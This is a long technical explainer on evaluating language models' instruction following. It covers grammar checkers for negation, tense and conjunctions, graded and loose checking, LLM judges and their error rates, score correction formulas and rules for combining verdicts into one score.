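A tagger needs a separate test on unusual verbs, because its accuracy on ordinary text does not guarantee accuracy on a story full of vivid verbs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) lists verb forms missing from the vocabulary of spaCy's small English model, including "fluttered", "gnawed" and "blared". The tagger can still label many unknown words correctly from their endings and the words around them.

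### Negation

Searching for whole words keeps the program from counting the "not" in "noticed" as a negative. A list of "not", "never", "no", "nobody", "nothing" and the ending "n't" covers most negative sentences. The program should also treat straight and curly apostrophes alike, or it may find "didn't" in one response and miss it in another.

It is less obvious whether "hardly" and the prefix "un-" make a sentence negative, but tag questions can test this. A negative statement normally takes a positive tag, as in "We did not see any lava, did we?", while a positive statement takes a negative one, as in "We saw lava, didn't we?" "We hardly saw any lava" is therefore negative, because its natural tag is "did we?", and "We were unlucky" is positive, because its natural tag is "weren't we?" A program that checks for negative words will wrongly fail the sentence with "hardly" if its list omits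 that word, and will wrongly pass "We were unlucky" if it accepts "un-". If it matches only the letters "un", it will also pass "We understood the danger".

The tag test also shows a weakness in the earlier definition, which required only a negative word. "Not long ago, we climbed a volcano" contains one but is a positive statement. A rule can exclude it by requiring the negative word to depend on the main verb, which a parser can check. The rule needs an exception for sentences like "We saw no lava", which is negative even though "no" depends on "lava".

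In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) collected positive and negative training sentences from Wikipedia. They accepted a sentence as negative only if "not", "n't" or "never" modified the main verb. For the positive sentences, they excluded any that contained one of over 200 expressions, including "refuse", "absence" and words like "unlucky".

A checker can combine two lists in the same way. It passes a sentence that satisfies the short-list rule, fails one with nothing from the long list, and sends the rest to a person or a judge. With "hardly" on the long list, both "We hardly saw any lava" and "We were unlucky" would go to review. Rezaei and Blanco cite an estimate that only about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, so many responses should not need review. The estimate also suggests that the default rate for this constraint is well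 above zero.

### Conjunction

The earlier definition accepts any conjunction that links two parts of a sentence, so "We saw lava and ash" passes, even though "and" only joins two nouns. If the designer wants linked clauses, that sentence should fail, and the checker needs a parser to find what the conjunction joins. A rule requiring a subject and a verb on each side correctly fails "lava and ash". It also fails "We climbed the volcano and saw lava", which has two verbs but one subject, and not every designer would want that. The prompt also has to state the stricter requirement, because a model that answers a request for "a conjunction" with "lava and ash" has done what the prompt asked.

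Many conjunctions have other uses. "But" means "except" in "We saw nothing but ash", "for" is a preposition in "We waited for the eruption", and "so" is an adverb in "It was so hot". A tagger can often tell these uses apart. However, it will also label "And" as a conjunction in "And we never went back", which is correct even though the word links nothing within the sentence. Some taggers label "when" as an adverb, so a checker that relies on the conjunction label can wrongly fail "We left when the ground shook".

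Bonás and colleagues use closed lists of unambiguous connectives. An English prompt could go further and require a specific connective, such as "because" or "although". That would make the check very reliable, but it would turn a test of grammar into a test of including a given word, which is probably easier for the model.

### Graded checks and cut-offs

A yes-or-no rule can be too harsh on long responses. If a model writes a page in the past tense and slips once into the present, a rule that requires every main verb to be past gives it the same 0 as a page written entirely in the present. A *graded check* returns a fraction instead, such as

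past-tense share = past-tense verbs / all finite verbs.

A finite verb carries tense, like "saw" or "sees", unlike "to see" or "seeing". A response with 18 past-tense verbs among 20 finite ones scores 90%. Each result is recorded as 0 or 1, so the checker applies a cut-off, for example by passing every response that scores at least 80%.

The choice of cut-off can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of model X's responses are entirely in the past tense and the other 40% have a past-tense share of 70%, while all of model Y's responses have a share of 90%. With a cut-off of 80%, Y ranks higher because all of its responses pass, compared with 60% of X's. With a cut-off of 95%, X ranks higher because 60% of its responses still pass and none of Y's do.

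| Model | Average share | Pass rate with an 80% cut-off | Pass rate with a 95% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The same cut-off is also stricter for short texts. A sentence with two finite verbs can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so one error fails it at any cut-off above 50%. A page with 20 finite verbs can contain several errors and still pass at a cut-off of 80%.

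Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, use graded checks to study what models do when a developer's instruction contradicts a user's. To tell past from present, their program divides the number of past-tense forms by the total number of past-tense, present-tense and base forms. Counting base forms penalizes negation, because a base form such as "see" does not always carry tense. In response A, "hiked" and "did" are past-tense forms and "see" is a base form, so the sentence scores two thirds, although both its clauses are in the past. With a cut-off of 80%, it would fail the tense check because of the base form it used to meet the negation constraint.

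The same checker passed some future-tense text as present tense because it treats a lack of past-tense forms as evidence of the present. One such response was full of phrases like "You will not be able to". Balp-Straffon and colleagues recommend looking for positive signs of the requested tense instead.

To set the cut-offs, they tried every value from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. They favoured values that best separated responses to the two opposing instructions when the prompt contained only one of them. They also favoured values that few responses scored close to, so that a small change in the cut-off would alter few verdicts. The first criterion assumes that models usually obeyed the single instruction. The cut-offs also vary by model, so two models could get different verdicts for identical text. For a ranking, choosing one cut-off in advance using hand-labelled responses is safer.

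Half marks are another way to credit partial success. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) scores each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages these scores to measure a story's adherence. A volcano sentence that met four constraints fully and had the right tense in only one of its two clauses would score 90%. With half marks, the evaluator has to define two boundaries, one between missed and partly met and another between partly and fully met.

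Exact counts can also hide partial success. Miaschi, Dell’Orletta and Venturi (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models via Linguistic Profiling*, asked five small models for sentences with a set number of nouns, verbs, pronouns, conjunctions and other features, and counted these features with a parser. Given no examples, Mistral 7B produced the right number of nouns in only 12.4% of its sentences. Yet the correlation between the requested and actual numbers was 0.93, so Mistral reliably wrote more nouns when the prompt asked for more. It produced the right number of coordinating conjunctions, such as "and", in 33.2% of sentences, but the correlation was only 0.42. If a prompt asks for exactly three nouns, the exact rate measures adherence, and the correlation helps to explain a low score.

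### Strict and loose checking

Chat models often add a line such as "Sure, here is a sentence about volcanoes:" before the answer. *Strict checking* applies the rule to the response exactly as the model wrote it. The added line has a present-tense verb, and its subject is not "we", so the response would fail on both tense and subject even if the volcano sentence below it met every constraint.

*Loose checking* applies the rule to edited copies of the response as well as the original. IFEval's loose check removes markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, which gives eight versions including the original. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. This prevents false failures caused by greetings, closing remarks and formatting marks.

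However, loose checking passes some responses that should fail, because an edit can delete the text that breaks the constraint. Suppose a prompt requires the past tense, and a model writes "We climbed Etna last year" on one line and "We live there now" on the next. Strict checking correctly fails this response, but loose checking passes it because deleting the last line removes the present-tense verb.

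Loose checking can give full credit when no version of the response meets every constraint. Suppose the first line is "We never sleep near volcanoes" and the second is "We camped below Etna, and we heard it rumble". The response meets the negation constraint only with its first line, and the past-tense constraint only without it. If the program tries the edits separately for each constraint, the response passes both. Requiring a single version to meet every constraint prevents this.

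Strict checking suits output that goes straight into another program or a published page, where an extra line is a failure, while loose checking suits a chat, where the reader can ignore it. Reporting both results shows how much of a model's error rate comes from extra text around the answer.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues use more targeted edits. For several constraints, their checkers remove refusals and comments about the instructions before scoring the rest, and ignore words that the response only quotes. Otherwise, a response that promised not to use the word "however" would break a ban on it by naming it. Deleting the first line would not help if the promise and the answer were on the same line.

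### Several grammar targets at once

*Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) tested a combination of attributes similar to the one in the volcano prompt. Its model rewrote sentences in a requested tense, voice and mood, with or without a negation, and an annotation tool checked the results. Accuracy was 98% for tense, 98% for mood, 97% for negation and 90% for voice, an average of about 96%. The same tool had labelled the training sentences, so these figures have the same weakness as the tense scores in the restaurant-review experiments. The model also tended to distort the content when it changed the voice, which none of the four accuracies measures.

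More recent work uses finer targets. The English Grammar Profile, a resource for language teachers, lists 1,222 grammar skills, each with a description, examples from learners' writing and a level from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). One A2 skill is using "enjoy" with an "-ing" verb, as in "We enjoy playing the piano". Some skills, such as using "but" to add an unexpected contrast, require interpretation.

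In *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025) wanted a chatbot to use the grammar that learners were studying. They trained detectors for 53 grammar skills involving negation, superlatives and "would", and kept the 28 whose positive results were correct at least 80% of the time. They lacked the labels to measure how many real cases the detectors missed.

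The most successful method tested combined extra training with *guided decoding*, in which classifiers influence the choice of each word. It met 86.7% of targets when the prompt had one target and 49.8% when it had six. The skills varied greatly in difficulty. No method produced "would" in reported speech in more than 7.9% of cases, while success with "can" in the negative reached 92.4%. GPT-4o rated the combined method's replies less appropriate than those of the unmodified Llama model, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 4.45.

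In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) had a model write several drafts of each reply in parallel. As the drafts grow, the program runs a quick search and favours those with promising words, such as "enjoy". It repeatedly drops weak drafts and copies strong ones. When a draft is complete, a stricter check parses it with spaCy and looks for the whole construction, such as "enjoy" linked to an "-ing" verb. The program then keeps the draft with the highest weight. For the past simple, the check accepts any text that contains a past-tense verb. That is enough when the construction only has to appear somewhere in the text, but it would be too lenient for the volcano prompt.

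These parser checks steer the writing, and another model, GPT-5-nano, scores the reply. It reads the description of each target and decides whether the reply contains that target. If the same program both steered and scored, a draft that exploited one of its errors would count as a success.

In the first experiment, the smallest model, Qwen 2 0.5B, wrote 125 replies covering five A2 skills. With a detailed prompt, its success rate rose from 58% with one draft to 98% with eight. It still reached 94% when McCurdy and colleagues restricted it to about 3,400 word forms that A2 learners usually know. They compare the 98% with the 96.3% that Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues reported in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times larger. The earlier figure came from a different scoring tool, and GPT-5-nano scored the same Llama texts at 85.8%, so Qwen's lead is probably larger than the difference between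 98% and 96.3%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same set of replies and agreed with GPT-5-nano in 94.5% of cases. The disagreements were concentrated among replies from the smallest models with the fewest drafts, so the starting figure of 58% is less certain than the final 98%. Eleven human raters also judged a sample. For Qwen 2 0.5B with unrestricted vocabulary, they found the target in 34.8% of cases with one draft and 98.5% with 16, compared with 50% and 100% for GPT-5-nano. Each condition had only six texts, but the raters also saw a clear improvement.

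The second experiment reused the prompts from Glandorf and colleagues, with one to six targets each. McCurdy and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano score the earlier study's texts again. All the figures below are percentages of targets met by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Scored by | 1 target | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | Original detectors | 77.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
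| Guided decoding | GPT-5-nano | 81.6 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Decoding plus training | Original detectors | 86.7 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Decoding plus training | GPT-5-nano | 86.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Parallel drafts: 1 | GPT-5-nano | 63.1 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 38.2 | 49.2 |
| Parallel drafts: 32 | GPT-5-nano | 86.6 | 86.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

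With six targets, the new method scores 68.2%, about three points above the best earlier method, guided decoding alone, which reaches 65.3% when GPT-5-nano scores it. The new method's score is 18 points above the 49.8% originally reported for the combined method, but nearly ten of those points come from the change of scorer. With two targets, the gain is a much more convincing 14 points. The new scorer also reverses the order of the two earlier methods' means, although the texts are the same.

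The human ratings support the direction of these results but leave the size of the gain uncertain. On a sample of prompts with six targets, the raters' figure rose from 42.9% with two drafts to 60.1% with 32. GPT-5-nano's figure for the same replies rose from 27.8% to 66.7%. Each figure is based on only three replies.

The targets in a six-target prompt can also overlap. One prompt asks for both "a limited range" and "an increasing range" of complex noun phrases with a superlative, so a single phrase could satisfy two of the six.

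Strong models can usually meet these targets one at a time. When McCurdy and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5.4 for each skill in the profile, it succeeded in 95.4% of cases at level A1 and 95.8% at C2. A test of current models therefore needs combinations of constraints to distinguish between them. GPT-5.4 also wrote usable checking programs for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills, after a script had fixed common coding errors. In the six-target experiment, the researchers had to revise the programs for eight skills by hand.

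### Measuring a checker's errors

Evaluators should compare a checker's results with human labels before trusting it. For each constraint, they can take one random sample of responses that the checker passed and another of responses that it failed. Two people then label the responses independently, without seeing the checker's results or the models' names, and settle any disagreements using the written definition.

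Suppose a past-tense checker passes 900 of 1,000 responses and fails 100. People label 100 responses from each group and find that 5 of the passes and 20 of the fails are wrong. Scaling up to all 1,000 responses gives these estimates:

| | People: met | People: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: pass | 855 | 45 |
| Checker: fail | 20 | 80 |

The checker is right 93.5% of the time. It passes 45 of the 125 responses that miss the constraint, a *false-pass rate* of 36%, and fails 20 of the 875 that meet it, a *false-fail rate* of about 2%. As a result, it gives the model a success rate of 90%, when the true rate is 87.5%. Its overall accuracy is high despite the false-pass rate because most responses meet the constraint.

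The same thing happens with judges. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of how well models keep to constraints over a long conversation, people and a judge labelled 486 items. People marked 61 as violating the constraint, and the judge passed 48 of those. Those 48 errors are only about 10% of all the items, but almost four fifths of the failures that people found.

Average scores can hide errors too. If a checker wrongly passes ten responses and wrongly fails ten others, its pass rate will match the human one. Evaluators have to compare the checker's labels with the human labels response by response, and separately for each model. For example, a checker that often fails responses with unusual verbs will penalize a model with a richer vocabulary.

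The labelled sample should be real model output. Glandorf and colleagues found that detectors trained on synthetic sentences were 62 percentage points less precise on real dialogue than on other synthetic sentences. The drop was 17 points for detectors trained on sentences assembled by hand.

A random sample may contain few difficult cases, so evaluators can add refusals, responses close to the cut-off, and responses that comment on their instructions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined such groups and revised 19 of their 41 checkers as a result. These added cases help evaluators find faults, but they should be left out of error rate estimates because they are harder than typical responses. After revising a checker, evaluators should estimate its error rates from a new random sample, since it may fit only the examples that prompted the change.

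## Using a language model as the judge

A program can't reliably check some constraints. Suppose the volcano prompt also asked for a calm tone and for a sentence that an eight-year-old would understand. A program can measure word length, but few eight-year-olds would understand "We stood on the lip of a vent in the crust", even though every word has one syllable. Tone, audience and persona usually need a judge, as does a topic that a text implies without naming. In the part of their test that covers such matters, Xu and colleagues used judges for 7,959 of the 10,003 requirements and programs for the rest.

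A judge can also check constraints that a program could check, but it can be much less accurate. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on their test ManyIFEval, which uses simple instructions such as word limits and required keywords. With five instructions per prompt, 57.4% of responses met all of them according to the programs, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o as the judge. With ten instructions, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. GPT-4o was apparently judging its own responses, since the program figures match its results on the test.

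GPT-4o must have passed at least about 57% of the responses that missed an instruction when there were five instructions, and at least about 56% when there were ten. These minimums assume that it correctly passed every response that met all its instructions. The two shares are almost the same, so GPT-4o's overestimate of the pass rate grew from 24 to 44 points mainly because more responses failed. Newer models are better judges than GPT-4o, but a program is still safer for counting words.

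Checking some constraints takes both a program and a language model. If each title in a response must be eight characters long, a program can count the characters but may fail to identify the titles. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *IF-CRITIC* when preparing examples to train a judging model. One language model picked out the relevant text, a script measured it, and another model revised its verdict using the measurement. Leaving out this step lowered the trained judge's average score by 3 to 7 points on four test sets. On three of them, the drop was larger than for any other single filtering step.

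### How well judges find missed constraints

In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 653 constraints from 141 instructions. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write the responses, because a stronger one would have produced few failures for the judges to detect. People labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as missed. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely (0.88 after correcting for chance).

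Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 11 versions. Accuracy ranged from 77.0% to 85.8%. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right for 555 of the 653 constraints, or 85.0%. Only three of the 11 versions beat that figure, all by less than a percentage point.

The *F1 score*, calculated separately for each label, is a better measure for this purpose. For missed constraints, it combines the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that are correct with the share of missed constraints that the judge finds. On this label, a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that never answers "no" scores 0. A judge that always answers "yes" averages 0.31 over the three labels, while the tested judges averaged between 0.44 and 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest average F1, 0.64, but was less accurate (82.8%) than Gemini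 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning (85.5%), which averaged only 0.52.

A larger comparison gives the same picture. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. People labelled most of the constraints, and programs settled those that came with a checking script. The test also measures how well a judge ranks responses to the same instruction, using pairs in which one response meets everything the other does and at least one constraint more. The ranking score is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance. A separate group of people did the same task for comparison:

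| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, missed constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The judges differ little on constraints that were met but greatly on those that were missed. The human score of 0.744 shows that some labels are debatable, so unclear constraints probably explain part of each model's shortfall. Judges did best on numbers and formatting. They did worst on style and on what suits a given situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. A program can't check style or suitability, so these constraints are among those that most need a judge.

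### Partly met constraints

A judge can answer only yes or no, or it can have a third option for constraints that a response partly meets. The third option gives more detail, but the judges in MCJudgeBench used it badly. Their F1 scores were lowest for partly met constraints, and most of the judges labelled such constraints "yes" more often than "partial", even though the prompt instructed them to be strict and not to reward fluent writing.

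The result table holds only 1s and 0s, so evaluators also have to decide how to score a "partial". By the human labels in MCJudgeBench, the constraint rate is 85.0% if partly met constraints count as missed, 87.5% if they get half marks, and 90.0% if they count as met. A judge that answers only yes or no also counts each partly met constraint as met or missed, but evaluators can't see which unless the question includes a rule for these cases.

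Evaluators can put the rule for judging a constraint in the question they give the judge. "Is the tone calm?" leaves the judge to decide how much alarm is too much. "Is every clause calm in tone, with no exclamation marks or words of panic?" gives a clearer reason to fail "We admired the crater, then ran for our lives". But the more specific question may not match what the prompt asked for, so evaluators should check that people reading the original prompt would reach the same verdicts.

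### One constraint per call or the whole list

A judge can receive one constraint at a time or the full list. With 1,000 responses and five constraints each, judging constraints separately takes 5,000 requests instead of 1,000, but it keeps the verdict on one constraint from influencing the next.

Wen and colleagues tested both methods with eight general-purpose models for IF-CRITIC. They used four sets of responses with 5,335 constraints in total, about a quarter of them missed. People labelled three of the sets and programs labelled the fourth. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for met and missed constraints:

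| Judge | One constraint per call | Whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.668 | 0.641 |

The top four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of them did better with the whole list, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well either way. The other four models did better with one constraint at a time. Wen and colleagues suggest that long reasoning lets a model use the list to see how the constraints relate, while for other models the list makes the task harder. No model's score differed by more than three points between the two methods, so the choice of model matters much more.

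The averages again hide the weakness on missed constraints. On one of the human-labelled sets, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.854 for met constraints and 0.362 for missed ones when it received the constraints one at a time. A judge that passed every constraint would have scored 0.832 for met constraints on that set. The judge that Wen and colleagues trained has only 14 billion parameters and receives the whole list at once. It averaged 0.866, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini scored higher on two of the four sets.

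Either method is better than asking for an overall verdict. In IF-RewardBench, GPT-5-mini's ranking score was 0.519 when it checked the listed constraints and 0.456 when it simply chose the better of two responses. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 0.395 and 0.288.

### When the verdict changes but the response does not

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with the usual randomness in its output. The verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of constraints for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 35.4% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

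They then set the randomness to its minimum and changed the judging prompt in three ways that should not affect the verdicts: reversing or shuffling the list of constraints, laying the list out differently, and moving the sections of the prompt around. Across the three changes together, 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts differed from the original. Lightly rewording or rearranging the response, which left the human labels unchanged, altered 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts.

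For most judges, changes to the prompt corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. The effects therefore tend to cancel out in an average over many constraints, but any single entry in the result table becomes less trustworthy. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was an exception. Of its verdicts that a new prompt either corrected or made wrong, 64% were made wrong.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge over repeated runs, but several less consistent judges had higher F1 scores. Turning on reasoning raised its average F1 score slightly, from 0.585 to 0.603, but also raised the share of constraints whose verdicts changed between runs from 2.9% to 14.1%.

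Some judges also fail to return a verdict in the required format. For Llama 3.2 3B, 10.5% of verdicts changed with the prompt, and this rises to 27.6% if unreadable output counts as a change. Evaluators should ask the judge again when a verdict is unreadable, leave the cell empty if that fails, and report how many cells are empty. Counting unreadable output as a missed constraint would lower the tested model's score because of the judge's mistake.

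### One judge or several

Xu and colleagues had three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, score the same responses from 14 models. The average full-compliance rate was 68.1% according to Opus, 64.3% according to GPT-OSS and 61.2% according to GPT-5.5. The highest and lowest scores for each model differed by 7.1 points on average and 8.7 at most. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score across the three judges was only 1.8 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's.

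On individual requirements, each pair of judges agreed between 92.7% and 94.5% of the time. But every judge passed about 90% of the requirements, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. For the closest pair, the agreement beyond chance was therefore roughly

(94.5 − 85) / (100 − 85) = 0.63.

Agreement was only moderate, ranging from 0.53 to 0.64 across the three pairs of judges. Yet the judges ranked the 14 models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Each model's score is based on thousands of verdicts, so many of the disagreements cancel out. A judge that is lenient with every model raises all the scores together, which has little effect on the ranking.

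The order was less reliable among models with similar scores, and a judge may also favour some models. GPT-OSS scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did, but the gap was even larger for two unrelated weak models, so Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured itself. There is more reason to suspect favouritism in Opus's scores. It scored itself and Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, about 8 points above the average of the other two judges, compared with 2 to 7 points for the other 12 models. Opus was also the only judge to place Sonnet 4.6 above both Gemini models. This could be favouritism, or the two Claude models may interpret requirements in the same way. In either case, it is safer to use a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

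Averaging the judges' scores, as Xu and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on any one judge. Evaluators can also combine the verdicts on each constraint, but a majority vote does little about leniency. Suppose each of three judges passes 99% of met constraints and 50% of missed ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If a model really meets 80% of its constraints, the results are:

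| Rule for passing a constraint | Met constraints passed | Missed constraints passed | Reported constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge passes it | 99.0% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| At least two of three pass it | 99.97% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| All three pass it | 97.0% | 12.5% | 80.1% |

A majority vote among three judges helps with missed constraints only if each judge catches more than half of them. If each judge passes 60% of missed constraints and their errors are independent, a majority passes 65%. Requiring all three judges to pass a constraint lowers this to 22%, but real judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. With strict judges, the same rule could fail too many good responses.

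Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from the same judge removes some of the random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. In IF-RewardBench, a majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing. Qwen-3-32B's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.296.

### Correcting a score for judge error

If evaluators know how often a judge is wrong, they can estimate the true constraint rate from the one it reports. To do this, they use a sample with human labels to measure the judge's false-pass rate, *f*, and its *true-pass rate*, *t*, which is the share of met constraints that it passes.

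Let *p* be the true constraint rate. The judge passes a share *t* of the met constraints and a share *f* of the missed ones, so the observed rate *q* is

*q* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* = *f* + *p* × (*t* − *f*), and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In words, the true rate equals the observed rate minus the false-pass rate, divided by the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. Take the single lenient judge in the table above, with a true-pass rate of 0.99 and a false-pass rate of 0.50. If the true constraint rate is 0.80, the judge reports

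0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.892,

and the correction recovers the true rate:

(0.892 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.80.

A false-pass rate of 0.50 is not far-fetched, since the judge in the earlier study of long conversations had one of 0.79.

The error grows when the score depends on several constraints at once. If a model meets or misses each of five constraints independently, and the judge's mistakes are also independent, the true full-compliance rate is 0.80⁵ = 0.33. The rate measured with the judge is 0.892⁵ = 0.56. An error of 9 points in the constraint rate becomes an error of about 24 points in the full-compliance rate.

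A lenient judge also makes models look more alike. If a second model has a true constraint rate of 0.90, the same judge gives it 0.941, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to about 5. The order stays the same as long as the judge has the same error rates for both models. This is one way judges can give different scores but the same ranking.

The order of the models can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a third model has a true constraint rate of 0.82, but its failures are more obvious, so the judge passes only 30% of them. Its observed rate is 0.866, below the first model's 0.892, although it is the better model. IF-RewardBench gives some reason to expect such differences, since its judges had more trouble ranking responses from stronger models. As with checkers, evaluators therefore need separate error rates for each model. If they have enough labels, they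 also need them for each type of constraint, because a judge may assess topic reliably but tone poorly.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are estimated accurately. If the lenient judge's false-pass rate were 0.40 instead of 0.50, an observed rate of 0.892 would mean a true rate of 0.83. The false-pass rate is usually harder to estimate because most constraints are met, so a random sample contains few failures. When *t* and *f* are close together, small errors in either can change the result greatly. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

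The formula corrects an overall rate but doesn't show which cells of the result table are wrong. To correct a full-compliance rate, evaluators can label whole responses and apply the same formula, with *t* as the share of fully compliant responses that the judge passes and *f* as the share of other responses that it passes. This avoids assuming that constraints and mistakes are independent.

### When a benchmark's judge is withdrawn

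Many published tests specify a commercial model as their judge, which its developer can withdraw. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, the training-method paper mentioned earlier, used seven tests. Three of them, including InFoBench, specified versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had since deprecated. The researchers replaced these judges with GPT-5.4-mini and kept each test's original judging prompts and scoring rules. They kept GPT-4o as the judge for a fourth test because it was still available.

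On each test, the same judge scored every training method in the paper, so the comparison between methods is still fair. Comparing the new scores with older published ones is not fair, because a difference could come from either the models or the judges.

The effect could easily be large. Suppose we replace the lenient judge above with one that has a true-pass rate of 0.97 and a false-pass rate of 0.20. The same responses, with a true constraint rate of 0.80, now score 0.816 instead of 0.892. With five independent constraints, as assumed earlier, the reported full-compliance rate falls from 0.56 to 0.36. A new model scored only by the second judge could look worse than an old one scored only by the first, even if the new model followed its prompts better.

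The best way to handle a change of judge is to save every response and have the new judge rescore them all. If the old judge is still available, evaluators can run both on the same responses to see how far the scores move and whether the ranking changes. If it is not, they can still measure the new judge's error rates on a saved set of human-labelled responses. Where only the old scores survive, evaluators can correct them using the old judge's error rates, provided somebody measured those before the judge became unavailable.

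Evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight judge and run it for as long as they like, even if its developer withdraws it. It may be less accurate than the best commercial models, but a developer's update will not change the copy's error rates on a given set of responses. With a commercial judge, evaluators should record the exact dated version, the judging prompt and the settings, since a new version under the same general name can change the scores.

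## Combining the results into one score

People comparing models usually want a single number rather than a full table of verdicts. The rule for combining the verdicts affects that number and can change which model ranks first.

### Four basic rules

Suppose a test has *m* prompts with one response to each, and prompt *i* has *n*ᵢ constraints. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 if it does not. Three of the basic rules are then:

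constraint rate = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *n*ᵢ)

prompt average = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ (Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / *n*ᵢ)

full-compliance rate = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × *s*ᵢ₃ × …)

The product in the last formula is 1 if the response meets all its constraints and 0 if it misses any. *SciMIF* (2026), a test of multimodal models on scientific tasks, sets out these three side by side. The fourth rule, the *average by constraint type*, gives every type equal weight. If there are *K* types, and responses meet type *k* in *c*ₖ of the *t*ₖ places where it occurs, then

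average by type = (1/*K*) × Σₖ (*c*ₖ / *t*ₖ).

| Rule | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint rate | What share of all the constraints did the model meet? | Prompts with many constraints dominate |
| Prompt average | What share of its constraints does an average response meet? | A constraint counts for less in a longer list |
| Average by type | How well does the model do on an average type? | The result depends on how the designers define the types |
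| Full-compliance rate | How often does a response meet everything? | One miss costs as much as ten |

The rules can diverge sharply when prompts have different numbers of constraints. Take one prompt with a single constraint, which the response meets, and another with nine constraints, of which the response meets three:

constraint rate = (1 + 3) / (1 + 9) = 40%

prompt average = (1/1 + 3/9) / 2 = 67%

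The constraint rate gives all ten constraints equal weight. The prompt average gives the two prompts equal weight, so the single constraint in one prompt counts as much as all nine in the other. The full-compliance rate also weights the prompts equally, and it is 50% because one of the two responses meets every constraint. It can therefore be higher than the constraint rate, but never higher than the prompt average.

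Models often meet a smaller share of the constraints in longer lists, which pulls the constraint rate below the prompt average. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with simple requests and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. A 2023 version of GPT-4 met 84.7% of the constraints in one-constraint prompts and 72.3% in five-constraint prompts. Averaging the five levels equally gives 77.2%, while weighting them by their number of constraints gives about 75.6%.

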